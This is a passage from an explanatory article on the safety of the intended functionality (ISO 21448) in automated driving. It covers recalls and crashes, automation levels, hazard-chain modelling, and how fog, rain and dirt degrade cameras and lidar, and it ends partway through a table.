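# Safety of the intended functionality in automated driving

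## Background: automated driving and hazards without a fault

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the part of automotive safety engineering that deals with vehicles that behave dangerously even though nothing in them has broken. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines it in ISO 21448 as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is either a gap or error in the requirements for some situation the vehicle meets, or a technical limit of a sensor, algorithm or actuator that works as built. SOTIF covers both driver assistance, where a person at the wheel supervises, and cars with nobody inside.

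On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. The car entered the water in San Antonio, Texas, floodwater from Salado Creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, as the television station WPXI reported in *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Sixteen days earlier, another empty Waymo had ended up in high water elsewhere in the city. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, the software could let a car slow down at standing water and then drive into it (NHTSA, 2026).

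That description suggests a software problem rather than a broken part. We can fairly safely infer that the software ran as its developers had written it, since the car slowed before it went in and Waymo responded by limiting driving in bad weather and working on new safeguards. US regulators use the word "defect" in recall papers for both inadequate designs and broken parts, so the word doesn't show which this was.

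### How a driving system senses, plans and acts

Engineers commonly divide a driving system into three stages: sense, plan and act. ISO 21448 follows the same division, with separate clauses on checking the sensing, the planning algorithms and the actuation.

Sensing begins with hardware. Most automated vehicles carry some mix of three sensor types:

- A camera records the light that reaches it as an image, which gives colour, shape and text but no direct measurement of distance.
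- A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, so that an echo after 400 nanoseconds means a surface 60 metres away, and many such echoes make up a three-dimensional cloud of points.
- A radar does something similar with radio waves, and the shift in their frequency also gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes, though with a coarser picture of its shape.

Perception software then turns these measurements into a description of the surroundings, such as the location of a pedestrian, the location and speed of a truck, the edge of a lane, and the areas of free road. Combining data from several sensors into one description is called fusion. Many systems also use a stored map and work out the vehicle's position on it.

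Planning software uses that description to predict how other road users will move, then computes a path and a speed. Actuation turns the plan into steering angle, braking and drive torque. The cycle repeats many times a second because a car at 40 mph covers about 18 metres every second.

The planner works only from the description that perception delivers. An error early in the chain therefore passes to the later stages, and a correct plan for the wrong description can still put the car in a creek. ISO calls the scene a vehicle perceives an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth", and applies the same words to the scene a human driver perceives. The planner may also compute a bad response to a good description.

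It is hard to tell from the outside which of these happened in San Antonio. The car slowed, which suggests that its software had detected something unusual ahead. The perception software may have identified a wet road without indicating the water's depth, or it may have identified deep water while the planning software lacked an adequate rule for water that a car cannot cross. NHTSA's one-sentence description fits both explanations, which would require quite different repairs.

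### Levels of automation

How much this matters depends on who is supposed to catch the error. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, from the engineering society SAE International, defines the usual six-level scale. ISO 21448 adopts these levels with the division of work below. "Fallback" means the response when the system fails or reaches a limit. A person or a system then has to take over the driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, usually a stop.

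| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human | Human | Human | Does not apply |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human and system together | Human | Human | Restricted |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Human | Human | Restricted |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Human who is ready to take over | Restricted |
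| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Restricted |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unrestricted |

The important distinction for safety is between levels 2 and 3. At levels 1 and 2, which engineers often group as driver assistance, a human has to watch the road throughout. From level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is on, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS). A level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so one vehicle can offer features at several levels.

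The levels also describe the roles people are meant to have under the system's design, regardless of what they do in practice. SAE gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

A fatal crash in Florida shows why that distinction matters. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S hit a tractor trailer that was crossing a highway west of Williston, and the Tesla's driver died. NHTSA found from the car's data that Autopilot, Tesla's bundle of driver-assistance features, was on, that the automatic emergency braking gave no warning and did not brake, and that the driver did not brake or steer either. According to Green Car Reports, the agency noted that such braking systems are meant to prevent rear-end collisions, whereas this trailer was side-on across the road. NHTSA closed the investigation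 because it saw no need for further examination, but added that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect existed. The design relied on the driver as the safeguard. A safety analysis that stops at that assumption doesn't cover the case where the driver isn't looking, which is why ISO counts inattention at level 2 among the things a developer must consider.

Automatic emergency braking has no SAE level because it intervenes only for a moment and does not drive on a sustained basis. ISO 21448 does cover it, since a braking system that misreads a scene can cause a crash whether or not it counts as automation.

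### The operational design domain

The last column of the table refers to the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the developer designed the system. ISO lists spatial, temporal, environmental and intrinsic conditions, so an ODD can specify certain roads, daylight hours and dry weather, as well as the vehicle's own speed, computing capacity and sensing range. A level 4 robotaxi may need no driver, but its developer may still restrict it to one city and to speeds below a certain limit.

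ISO adds a note that "designed" here means "specified". The ODD is therefore a written specification, and it protects people only if the vehicle or its operators can tell when conditions have moved outside it. A city boundary is easy to check against a map, but a road's position on the map does not show that a metre of water has covered it in the past hour.

Restricting the domain is nevertheless the fastest remedy a developer has. Waymo tightened its weather-related controls and changed its vehicles' maps on the day of the flood, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). These changes in effect narrowed the conditions in which its cars would drive. Waymo was still developing a permanent software remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

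### The gap in ISO 26262

Car makers had a thorough safety standard, the ISO 26262 series, before SOTIF had a name. It covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who follow it begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They list what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle, such as unintended full braking on a motorway, and set a safety goal for each hazard. They then take measures against random hardware failures, such as a memory cell that flips, and systematic failures, such as a coding error in every copy of the program.

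All this measures the system against what its developers meant it to do. According to the introduction to ISO 21448, the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses faults that make the system deviate from it. This assumption is reasonable for an airbag, because engineers can state fairly completely when it should inflate, and the danger is that it inflates at other times or not at all. ISO 21448 excludes airbags and stability control on the grounds that well-established methods for them exist.

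A system that has to interpret an open road is different because nobody can list in advance everything the road may contain. If engineers had assessed the San Antonio car using ISO 26262 alone, they would have checked whether the sensors had power, the data arrived uncorrupted, the computer executed its program correctly and the brakes responded to commands, and the car could have passed every check.

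A planner with no proper rule for floods could be seen as having a design mistake, which is a systematic fault and so already covered by ISO 26262. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be read this way, but replies that the measures against them are different. The measures do differ. A second computer guards against the breakdown of the first, but if both run the same planner, both will steer into the same water. Comparing the program with its specification finds coding errors, but it won't reveal the missing rule if the specification doesn't mention floods.

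Even after an accident, it can be hard to tell a design shortcoming from a fault such as a coding error. Fox Business reports that, according to regulators, 100% of the recalled Waymo vehicles had the problem. Either a shortcoming in the cars' shared design or a coding error would be expected to produce that figure. Only comparing the software with its requirements could show which it was.

### From the 2019 specification to the 2022 standard

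ISO first addressed the gap with ISO/PAS 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, published in January 2019. A publicly available specification (PAS) is a document that ISO can issue sooner than a full standard and with less formal agreement. The 54-page document was intended for emergency intervention systems and for driver assistance of levels 1 and 2. ISO wrote that developers of more automated vehicles could also consider it but might need additional measures.

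That was a large reservation, because at levels 1 and 2 the human driver can still step in, while from level 3 the system has to work without constant supervision. ISO put a draft of the full standard to a vote between January and April 2021 (ISO, 2021) and published it as ISO 21448 in June 2022. The standard covers levels 1 to 5. ISO also reworked the definitions to make the hazard model clearer and added a clause on the period after customers start to use the function, including field monitoring.

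The 2019 definition of SOTIF referred to hazards from "reasonably foreseeable misuse by persons" as well as from functional insufficiencies. The 2022 definition refers only to functional insufficiencies. Misuse that can directly set off dangerous behaviour, such as switching on a motorway function in a city street, now counts as a possible triggering condition, the term for a circumstance that starts the harmful chain of events. Neither document covers deliberate tampering.

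The 2022 scope also covers remote operators and back-office communication that can affect what the vehicle does. It can include the optical quality of the windscreen in front of a camera, and the mounting of a sensor if vibration there makes the sensor's output noisy. It includes information from maps and roadside infrastructure wherever an error in that information could lead to harm.

Both introductions give examples of how a system without faults can become hazardous, but the wording changed between them in a way that is relevant to the San Antonio case. In 2019, ISO first listed a function's inability to "correctly comprehend the situation" and operate safely, and mentioned machine learning as part of this example. It then listed insufficient robustness to variations in sensor input or to diverse environmental conditions.

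In 2022 ISO instead listed the inability to perceive the environment correctly first. It kept lack of robustness on the list and added heuristics for fusion to that entry. These are the rules of thumb software uses to reconcile sensors that disagree, as when the radar detects an object and the camera does not. ISO also listed unexpected behaviour caused by the decision-making algorithm or by a mismatch with what people expect, and it linked machine learning to all of these causes.

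The newer list fits the chain of sensing, planning and acting better, and it is easier to divide among engineering teams. But "comprehend" included working out what a correctly perceived scene requires, which neither "perceive" nor "decide" quite covers. ISO kept the idea elsewhere. The 2022 standard applies where situational awareness, which it defines as "understanding of the situation", is essential to safety. Still, a team that worked only from the list of examples could test water detection and the rule for flooded roads separately, pass both tests, and ship a car in which detecting water never activates the rule.

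### Neighbouring standards and the coming revision

ISO 21448 leaves several hazards to other documents. Two of them matter most for automated driving:

- ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for components that use artificial intelligence, with a model of how their errors arise and guidance on data, safety requirements and testing.
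- ISO/SAE 21434, ISO/SAE's *Road Vehicles* (2021), sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk from the first concept of a vehicle's electronics to their decommissioning.

ISO assigns foreseeable misuse and the effects of a vehicle's surroundings to both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. For example, heavy rain that leaves a working camera with a useless image falls under SOTIF, whereas electromagnetic interference that makes a circuit malfunction falls under functional safety. Specialised standards cover hazards from the technology itself, such as eye damage from a lidar beam.

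ISO is revising ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. According to the *Road vehicles* project page of DIN, the German standards institute, the project started on 14 October 2025 and belongs to ISO's functional safety group. The second edition entered the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, and no later stage was found. The scope statement on the project's record is still identical to the 2022 version, but this is weak evidence about the new edition's content, since a project can keep the old scope until its experts agree on a new one.

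The first edition of ISO 21448 took about fourteen months from the close of the draft vote to publication, and the second has not yet reached that vote. At that pace, the 2022 text will remain in force through at least 2027. In February 2026, ISO also marked the related ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, and DIN lists a working draft for a new edition of ISO 26262 Part 7, which covers production, operation, service and decommissioning.

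## What counts as a hazard of the intended functionality

ISO 21448 models a hazard as a chain of causes that starts with a functional insufficiency, a weakness in the design, and can end in injury. A triggering condition on the road activates the insufficiency, and the vehicle then behaves hazardously. Someone gets hurt only if this happens in a scenario where it can do harm and nobody brings the situation under control in time.

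### The links of the chain

ISO (2022) illustrates an insufficiency of specification with adaptive cruise control whose requirements define the following distance incompletely, so that the car drives too close to the one in front. A sensor's limited range is an example of a performance insufficiency. Both terms apply only once engineers have established that the weakness can contribute to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to catch foreseeable misuse. Until then, ISO calls it a potential functional insufficiency.

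An insufficiency can lie in the whole vehicle or in one element, such as a camera. When road conditions activate an element's insufficiency, the element delivers a wrong result, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. If this alone makes the vehicle behave hazardously, the element has a single-point insufficiency. If a second element would also have to deliver a wrong result, for example because a radar covers the same area as the camera, it is a multiple-point insufficiency.

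The triggering condition is the part of a scenario that sets off the system's reaction. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), a study of path-planning software, gives the example of a cruise-control radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. This limit has no effect on a straight road, but on a curve the radar detects a slower vehicle ahead late. The late detection requires both the curve and the slower vehicle. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which develops an error model for AI-based driving systems, treats a triggering condition as a combination of scenario conditions.

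Hazardous behaviour is something the whole vehicle does or fails to do. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that omissions, such as not slowing down, make up a large share of it.

ISO separates the condition that triggers the behaviour from the scenario in which the behaviour can do harm. In its example of a triggering condition, an automatic emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard. The trigger is the set of circumstances that make the sign look like a vehicle. The braking probably hurts nobody unless another car is following closely, and that car plays no part in causing the mistake.

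A hazard that coincides with such a scenario is a hazardous event, and people may still be able to control it. The driver of an assisted car can override the braking, and the driver behind can swerve. ISO's definition of controllability, taken from ISO 26262, covers only the reactions of the people involved. Putze and colleagues suggest adding the system itself, since a driverless car has no driver to correct it.

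Harm, the last link, means physical injury or damage to people's health. ISO also took this definition from ISO 26262, and it excludes property damage. The empty Waymo that floodwater carried into Salado Creek was a hazard in ISO's sense, but the loss of the car did not count as harm.

### Two pedestrians

Two cases show how the links fit together. In the first, adapted from a case study in *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a pedestrian is about to step out from between parked vehicles on an inner-city street, and the developers' requirements do not cover hidden areas. In the second, which is made up, fog scatters so much light that the car's sensors cannot resolve a pedestrian more than 25 metres away.

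| Link | Pedestrian behind parked cars | Pedestrian in fog | One way to remove the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | No requirement covers hidden areas that may contain a pedestrian | The sensors cannot resolve a pedestrian beyond 25 m in dense fog | Write the missing requirement, or fit a sensor that works better in fog |
| Triggering condition | A pedestrian stands in the hidden area | Dense fog lies on the road | Keep the car away from such streets, or park it in fog |
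| Hazardous behaviour | The car keeps to its lane too fast to stop for someone who steps out | The car drives at 60 km/h and needs 28 m to stop | Slow down |
| Scenario that allows harm | The pedestrian steps into the lane just ahead | A pedestrian is crossing just ahead | Put a barrier between pedestrians and the lane |
| Lack of control | The car brakes too late and the pedestrian cannot jump back | Neither the car nor the pedestrian reacts in time | A human driver or the pedestrian reacts in time |
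| Harm | The car injures the pedestrian | The car injures the pedestrian | |

The stopping distance is based on the assumption that the car starts to brake half a second after detection and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. At 50 km/h, the same car stops in about 21 metres, before it reaches the pedestrian. Driving at this speed removes the hazardous behaviour and so prevents the injury, even though the sensors and the fog are the same.

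The two kinds of insufficiency overlap more than the table shows. No lidar or camera can detect anything through a parked van, so the first case also involves a technical limit. In the second case, a requirement to slow down in fog would have prevented the injury, so the specification was arguably incomplete. The label mostly depends on which repair the engineers have in mind. They can reasonably record both insufficiencies when both are present, since either repair might be cheaper.

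Engineers also disagree about where the collision belongs in the chain of events leading to harm. Nolte and colleagues treat the collision with the pedestrian as the hazardous event. Putze and colleagues prefer to identify hazards well before the impact, such as an unsafe distance, because emergency braking can help until the moment of contact. Identifying hazards earlier seems more useful for design, because an analysis that starts at the collision leaves airbags and crumple zones as the main ways to limit harm, and they do little for a pedestrian.

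### The chain as a product of probabilities

Putze and colleagues also write the chain as a calculation. Let T be a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour, E a hazardous event and H the harm. The vertical bar means "given that". Then

P(H) ≤ the sum, over all identified combinations of T, B and E, of P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

The functional insufficiency determines P(B | T), the probability that the vehicle behaves hazardously once the condition is present, rather than having a separate factor. Repairing the insufficiency completely brings this probability to zero. The third factor accounts for the harmful scenario and the fourth for the lack of control. If any factor is zero, its product is zero, which corresponds to the rule that removing any one link prevents the harm.

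The rule applies to one chain at a time, and several chains can lead to the same injury. Putze and colleagues give the example of an automated car driving behind a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car may be unable to detect the ice properly and therefore follow too closely. It may also have a badly specified evasive manoeuvre for falling loads. Either weakness can lead to ice hitting the car and injuring its passengers, so a better sensor would remove only one of the two terms from the sum.

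The inequality assumes that harm arises only through combinations someone has identified, so the calculated total leaves out harm from any other combination, however frequent.

Another problem is that ISO never defines "hazardous behaviour", although it uses the term to define hazards, triggering conditions and both kinds of insufficiency. Putze and colleagues point out that the term can't be defined by its causes or consequences, because the definitions of those already depend on it. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper on hazard analysis, also remarks on the missing definition. Putze and colleagues propose starting from harm, defining a hazard as any potential source of harm and hazardous behaviour as whatever the function does that can lead to a hazard.

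This matters because someone has to count these events. In ISO's example of the misread road sign, the car brakes "at X g for Y seconds", with no values given for X or Y. ISO lets developers set physical thresholds for hazardous behaviour as part of an acceptance criterion. Two manufacturers with different thresholds could therefore report very different rates of such behaviour for cars that brake the same way.

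### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

ISO sorts all the scenarios relevant to a function according to whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developer knows about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The work consists of shrinking area 2 (known hazardous scenarios) and area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios). Testing and analysis turn unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones. Design changes make the known ones harmless or rare enough, and restricting the operational design domain excludes some of them. The fog case starts in area 3 if no one has tried the sensors in fog, moves to area 2 after a test drive, and reaches area 1 when the car slows down reliably. The category depends on the system as well as the road, so the same fog could be in area 1 for a car with a better sensor.

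Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress ISO's warning that the size of an area shows how many scenarios it contains, not how risky they are. One hazardous scenario that a fleet meets every day can matter more than a thousand that it meets once each in ten years. The aim is a sufficiently low residual risk, so ISO does not require either area to be empty. Developers evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly but must rely on statistical testing for unknown ones.

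A scenario can be unknown even when every factor in it is known. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, distinguishes unknown factors from unknown combinations of known factors. For example, engineers may have tested heavy rain, glare and a sudden cut-in by another car separately, but never all three together. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of factors, so unknown combinations are probably much more common than unknown factors.

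The diagram also doesn't measure the size of area 3. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), another literature review, ISO lists 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but gives no metric for the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability. The diagram helps organise work, but a team that says area 3 has shrunk by half has no obvious way to prove it.

Knowing about a hazardous scenario helps only once someone acts on it. By the time of the Salado Creek flood, the earlier incident in San Antonio had arguably moved flooded roads into area 2 for Waymo, yet its cars were still driving into them.

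### Hard cases at the boundary

Dirt and cracks on a camera lens can ruin an image in much the same way. Dirt on an undamaged lens falls under SOTIF, because the camera still works as built and something outside it has spoiled the view. A cracked lens is a fault, which ISO 26262 covers. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction, assigning hardware, calibration and software defects to ISO 26262 and interference from the environment to SOTIF.

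They nevertheless use the word "fault" for both, because both corrupt the output, and they keep a separate category for causes that act together. For example, a hairline crack that lets in moisture, which fogs the lens on cold mornings, would need both analyses. The division is still useful because the remedies differ, such as a washer nozzle for dirt and a stronger lens for cracks. A function that detects unusable images could help with both.

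Calibration errors are harder to classify. Suppose a camera's mounting shifts by half a degree over ten years. At 100 metres, this puts an object about 0.9 metres to one side of its true position, which is about a quarter of the width of a typical motorway lane. Possenti and colleagues group calibration errors with faults, which is clearly right if the mounting moved further than its specification allows. But if the specification allowed half a degree, no part is defective. The tolerance was too wide, which is an insufficiency of specification. The same shift can therefore fall under either standard, depending on the specified tolerance.

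People make up another group of hard cases. ISO defines misuse as use in a way the manufacturer did not intend, and divides it by its effect:

- Direct misuse, such as using a motorway function in a city, can help cause the hazardous behaviour.
- Indirect misuse makes the behaviour harder to control or the injuries worse. ISO's examples are a driver who falls asleep while a hands-free level 2 system is steering, and a passenger who unbuckles the seat belt in an automated car.

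An inattentive driver at level 2 usually belongs in the second group. ISO gives an example in which a camera monitors the driver. One triggering condition makes the sensing fail, so the car follows a wrong path, and another makes the camera miss that the driver is not watching. Harm requires both conditions and the driver's inattention. A developer can therefore prevent the harm in this case by improving either the sensing or the monitoring, even if the driver is no more attentive.

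ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate defeat of the system, which ISO calls feature abuse. The 2021 draft gave the example of a substitute hand that defeats a check for hands on the steering wheel. The exclusion depends on intention, so it applies even to abuse that a manufacturer can easily foresee, such as some drivers hanging a weight on the wheel. ISO also acknowledges that misuse can come from overconfidence in a system, which could also lead a driver to attach the weight. The exclusion limits what the standard requires of developers. It is not evidence that the risk is small, and a manufacturer that knows of widespread abuse would be unwise to disregard it.

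A sticker designed to make a camera misread a road sign raises a similar problem. ISO leaves cybersecurity threats to ISO/SAE 21434. However, *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) uses the SOTIF process to study attacks on sensors, on the grounds that they fit the concept of a performance limitation well. It also notes that ISO/SAE 21434 focuses on managing security risk and does not address specific attacks.

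There is a good case for using both standards here. The weakness that the sticker exploits may also affect signs with graffiti or peeling paint, and engineers can look for it without knowing anyone's motives. They can use traffic data to estimate how often signs peel, but that data is a poor guide to the probability of an attack, because an attacker chooses the pattern most likely to fool the camera and puts it where it will do the most damage.

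### The objection that these are ordinary systematic faults

The missing flood rule could be called a systematic fault, and if all functional insufficiencies are only systematic faults, SOTIF needs no category of its own. ISO replies that the measures differ and that ISO 26262 covers only deviations from the intended functionality.

This reply is strong for the vehicle as a whole, because ISO defines the intended functionality as the specified functionality, so a car that follows an incomplete specification has not deviated from its intended functionality. The reply is weaker for individual elements. If the car as a whole is required not to hit pedestrians, but the requirements for its perception software omit hidden areas, the software prevents the car from doing what its developers specified. *STEAM & MoSAFE* accepts that both standards deal with the insufficiencies of components, and adds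 that ISO 26262 does not yet cover those of AI components well enough.

The better defence of the separate category is therefore practical. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) shows what can go wrong without it. ISO 26262 rates hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, and uses these ratings to assign an integrity level from A to D. Low-risk combinations get the label QM, for quality management, instead of a level. In the paper, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm analyse a level 2 hands-off driving feature that might switch on when it should not, because its perception software wrongly classifies the road as suitable.

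Their ISO 26262 analysis rated the safety goal QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. In their SOTIF analysis, the same feature had a hazard with severity 2 (severe and life-threatening injuries, with survival probable) and controllability 2 (normally controllable). Under ISO 26262, this combination stays at QM only when exposure is low. ISO 21448 leaves exposure out of its first screening, so any hazard goes forward if its severity and controllability are both above zero. The feature therefore needed further SOTIF work even though it had no integrity level. They assumed, rather than measured, that its risk exceeded the acceptable limit, so the case shows a gap between the two procedures but not how dangerous that gap is.

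Putze and colleagues call the simpler screening a possible regression from ISO 26262, because it drops exposure and reduces the other two ratings to a yes or no, and ISO does not explain why this is enough. Dropping exposure does err on the side of caution, since no hazard can be excluded at the start merely because it is rare.

*The Safety Shell* (2023), which proposes an architecture for handling insufficiencies, cites a study of disengagements, the occasions on which an automated car under test stops driving itself. Faults caused 14% of the disengagements investigated and functional insufficiencies caused 69%, so a safety process that covered only faults would miss most of these problems. Because test drivers supervised the cars, the figures are weak evidence about crashes, and sorting the causes required some of the same difficult distinctions described above.

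Abbaspour and colleagues report a common but mistaken belief that a QM component can have no SOTIF hazards either. Dividing safety between two standards makes this mistake easier to make, since each team may think the other has dealt with the component.

### "Working as designed" when training sets the rules

The reply to the objection relies on a specification from which the system can deviate. For a learned function, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians, much of that specification does not exist. Engineers choose the network's structure and the labelled images, but training sets the parameters that determine which patterns count as a person. Nolte and colleagues quote ISO/PAS 8800, which likewise defines an AI model as a construct that makes inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge".

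The phrase "works as designed" is almost useless for judging safety if it means only that the computer correctly executes a pedestrian-detection network's trained parameters. By that definition, every missed pedestrian is as designed unless a hardware fault, such as a flipped memory cell, caused the miss.

Suppose a statistical requirement is that the network must detect 99.9% of the pedestrians in a set of test images. The network can meet this requirement and still miss one pedestrian in a thousand, and the requirement does not restrict which ones it misses. If most of them are people in wheelchairs, the network has a serious weakness that the average does not show. The test images may also lack some of what the car will encounter on the road.

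ISO's definitions do not settle what counts as a hazard of the intended functionality. A note describes intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal, given the inherent limits of the technology. Read literally, this makes a network's known blind spots part of the intended behaviour. That does not excuse the developer, because SOTIF concerns whether the intended functionality is itself safe. But Putze and colleagues observe that what society demands, what engineers intend and what the specification contains can all differ, and ISO equates the last two.

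Koopman and Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that safety should require good behaviour inside the specified domain and also an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event forces the vehicle out of that domain at short notice. This is particularly relevant for a learned function, since its developers may have no training images of the event.

### Starting from behaviour

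Nolte and colleagues propose starting the analysis with what the vehicle should do in traffic and considering the causes of any misbehaviour later. Developers first collect what laws, standards and the people affected expect of the vehicle. They then describe the situations it will meet and how it should manoeuvre in them, without referring to any sensor or algorithm.

For the pedestrian behind the parked cars, the hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to stop in time. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. Engineers can define both without knowing whether a broken circuit, a weak sensor, a badly trained network or a missing requirement would make the car drive too fast. They look for those causes afterwards, using the standard that fits each one.

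In the SOTIF part of the case study, the authors find that the specification does not cover hidden areas. They add a competency, responding to hidden vulnerable road users, and derive a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas. The network still has no complete specification, but the developers can now compare the car's behaviour with a description of good behaviour that does not depend on the network.

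The approach also helps separate problems that AI causes from problems that any automated car would have. According to Nolte and colleagues, the uncertainty of an open road affects hand-written rules as well as learned ones. The problems specific to learned components are that engineers cannot follow their inner workings and that a slight change in the input can greatly change the output. If the developers forgot about hidden pedestrians, replacing the neural network with hand-written code would not help.

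The authors present this as a starting point, and their case study is hypothetical. It offers no evidence that teams who work this way find more hazards than others. It also doesn't show how to turn "prevent collisions" into an error rate that a perception network has to meet, which the authors leave to further research. Someone also has to think of the pedestrian behind the parked cars, and the case study begins with that scenario already chosen.

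## How weather, light and dirt change what sensors measure

The data a pedestrian-detection network receives limit how well it can perform. Fog, rain, low sun and mud change those data even when no sensor is faulty, so they can be what ISO 21448 calls triggering conditions for performance insufficiencies. Cameras, lidars and radars measure different things, so the same weather can ruin one sensor's data and barely affect another's.

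### Cameras: contrast, glare and drops

A camera measures how much light reaches each pixel, but software finds a pedestrian through differences in the image, such as a dark coat against a pale road. Detection therefore depends on contrast, which is the difference in brightness between an object and its background, divided by the brightness of the background. A camera can collect plenty of light and still produce an image with too little contrast to be useful.

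Fog droplets scatter some of the object's light away from the camera. They also scatter daylight towards it, which makes a dark object look paler with distance until it matches the background. In 1924, Koschmieder described the effect with a formula:

C(d) = C₀ × exp(−βd)

Here C(d) is the contrast at a distance of d metres, C₀ is the contrast close up, and exp is the exponential function. The extinction coefficient β is the rate at which the air removes light from a beam. If β is 0.03 per metre, each metre of air removes about 3% of the remaining light. The formula applies to objects seen against the horizon in even daylight, so it is only a rough guide for a pedestrian in front of a hedge.

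Low sun can saturate the pixels in part of a camera image, meaning they reach the maximum brightness they can record. Everything in that part of the image comes out equally white, so a traffic light just below the sun can vanish. The camera can shorten its exposure, but then the shaded parts of the scene may turn black.

Drops and dirt on the glass in front of the lens can degrade a sensor's measurements more than the weather itself does. Britain's National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office, the national weather service, ran cameras, lidars and radars side by side at an outdoor site from January 2022 to March 2024, with fixed targets up to 250 metres away. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) analyses several days from this test. On 20 October 2022 it rained twice, first at over 100 mm per hour and later at less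 than 7 mm per hour.

The camera's images lost sharpness as the downpour grew heavier. In the lighter rain, they stayed sharp for about half an hour, until drops formed on the window of the camera's housing. At times the images were then less sharp than in the downpour. The comparison is imperfect because the heaviest rain fell before sunrise, when the target was hard to make out anyway. Still, it suggests that rain gauge readings are a poor guide to image quality, and that a wiper could matter more than a better lens.

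### Lidar: weak echoes and false ones

A lidar needs enough of its own light to come back. For a target wide enough to catch the whole beam, the returning power is

P(R) = K × exp(−2βR) / R²

P(R) is the power received from a target R metres away. K combines the laser's power, the size of the receiver's lens and the reflectivity of the target. The R² accounts for light spreading out on its way back from a rough surface, even in clear air, and the 2 accounts for the pulse crossing the fog twice.

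Fog also reflects part of the lidar pulse back to the sensor. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset with graded fog, simulates this by comparing the fog's echo with the weakened echo from the object. If the fog's echo is stronger, a false point closer to the car replaces the object's point. Otherwise, the object's point stays in place but becomes fainter. In dense fog, this produces a cloud of false points around the sensor and very few points beyond it.

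The number of false points depends on the lidar model as well as the fog, so test results for one lidar are a poor guide to another. *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* compared three lidars outdoors. A Blickfeld model started to report more points from the air itself once visibility fell below 2,500 metres, and an Ouster model below 800 metres. A Velodyne model reported almost no such points at any visibility.

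Some of the loss comes from signal processing. A lidar's receiver picks up a continuous signal, and conventional software keeps only the clear peaks. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a dataset with 7,527 real recordings of the full signal in fog, shows that this method discards most of the returns from objects when the fog is dense. Better software may recover some of them, although the recordings were made in artificial fog and include only nearby vehicles.

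Surfaces can cause gaps in lidar data even in clear air. Very dark materials absorb so much of the pulse that no measurable echo returns. Possenti and colleagues also list water on asphalt, which absorbs laser light and leaves holes in the lidar's image of the ground. When a car approaches a flooded road, as in San Antonio, such a hole probably doesn't show whether the water is two millimetres or a metre deep.

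### Fog with a visibility of 100 metres

Meteorologists describe fog by its meteorological optical range, which the World Meteorological Organization's *Measurement of Visibility* defines as the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. If P is this range and β is the extinction coefficient, then exp(−βP) = 0.05, so β = ln(20)/P, or about 3/P. For a range of 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre.

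The table shows what remains at several distances, assuming β is the same at the lidar's wavelength as for visible light. The lidar column leaves out the R² term, so it shows only the loss from fog. The stopping distances use the same reaction time and braking as the fog example in the previous section.

| Distance | Contrast left | Lidar signal left | Meaning for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 m | 53% | 28% | Stopping distance from 50 km/h |
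| 50 m | 22% | 5% | |
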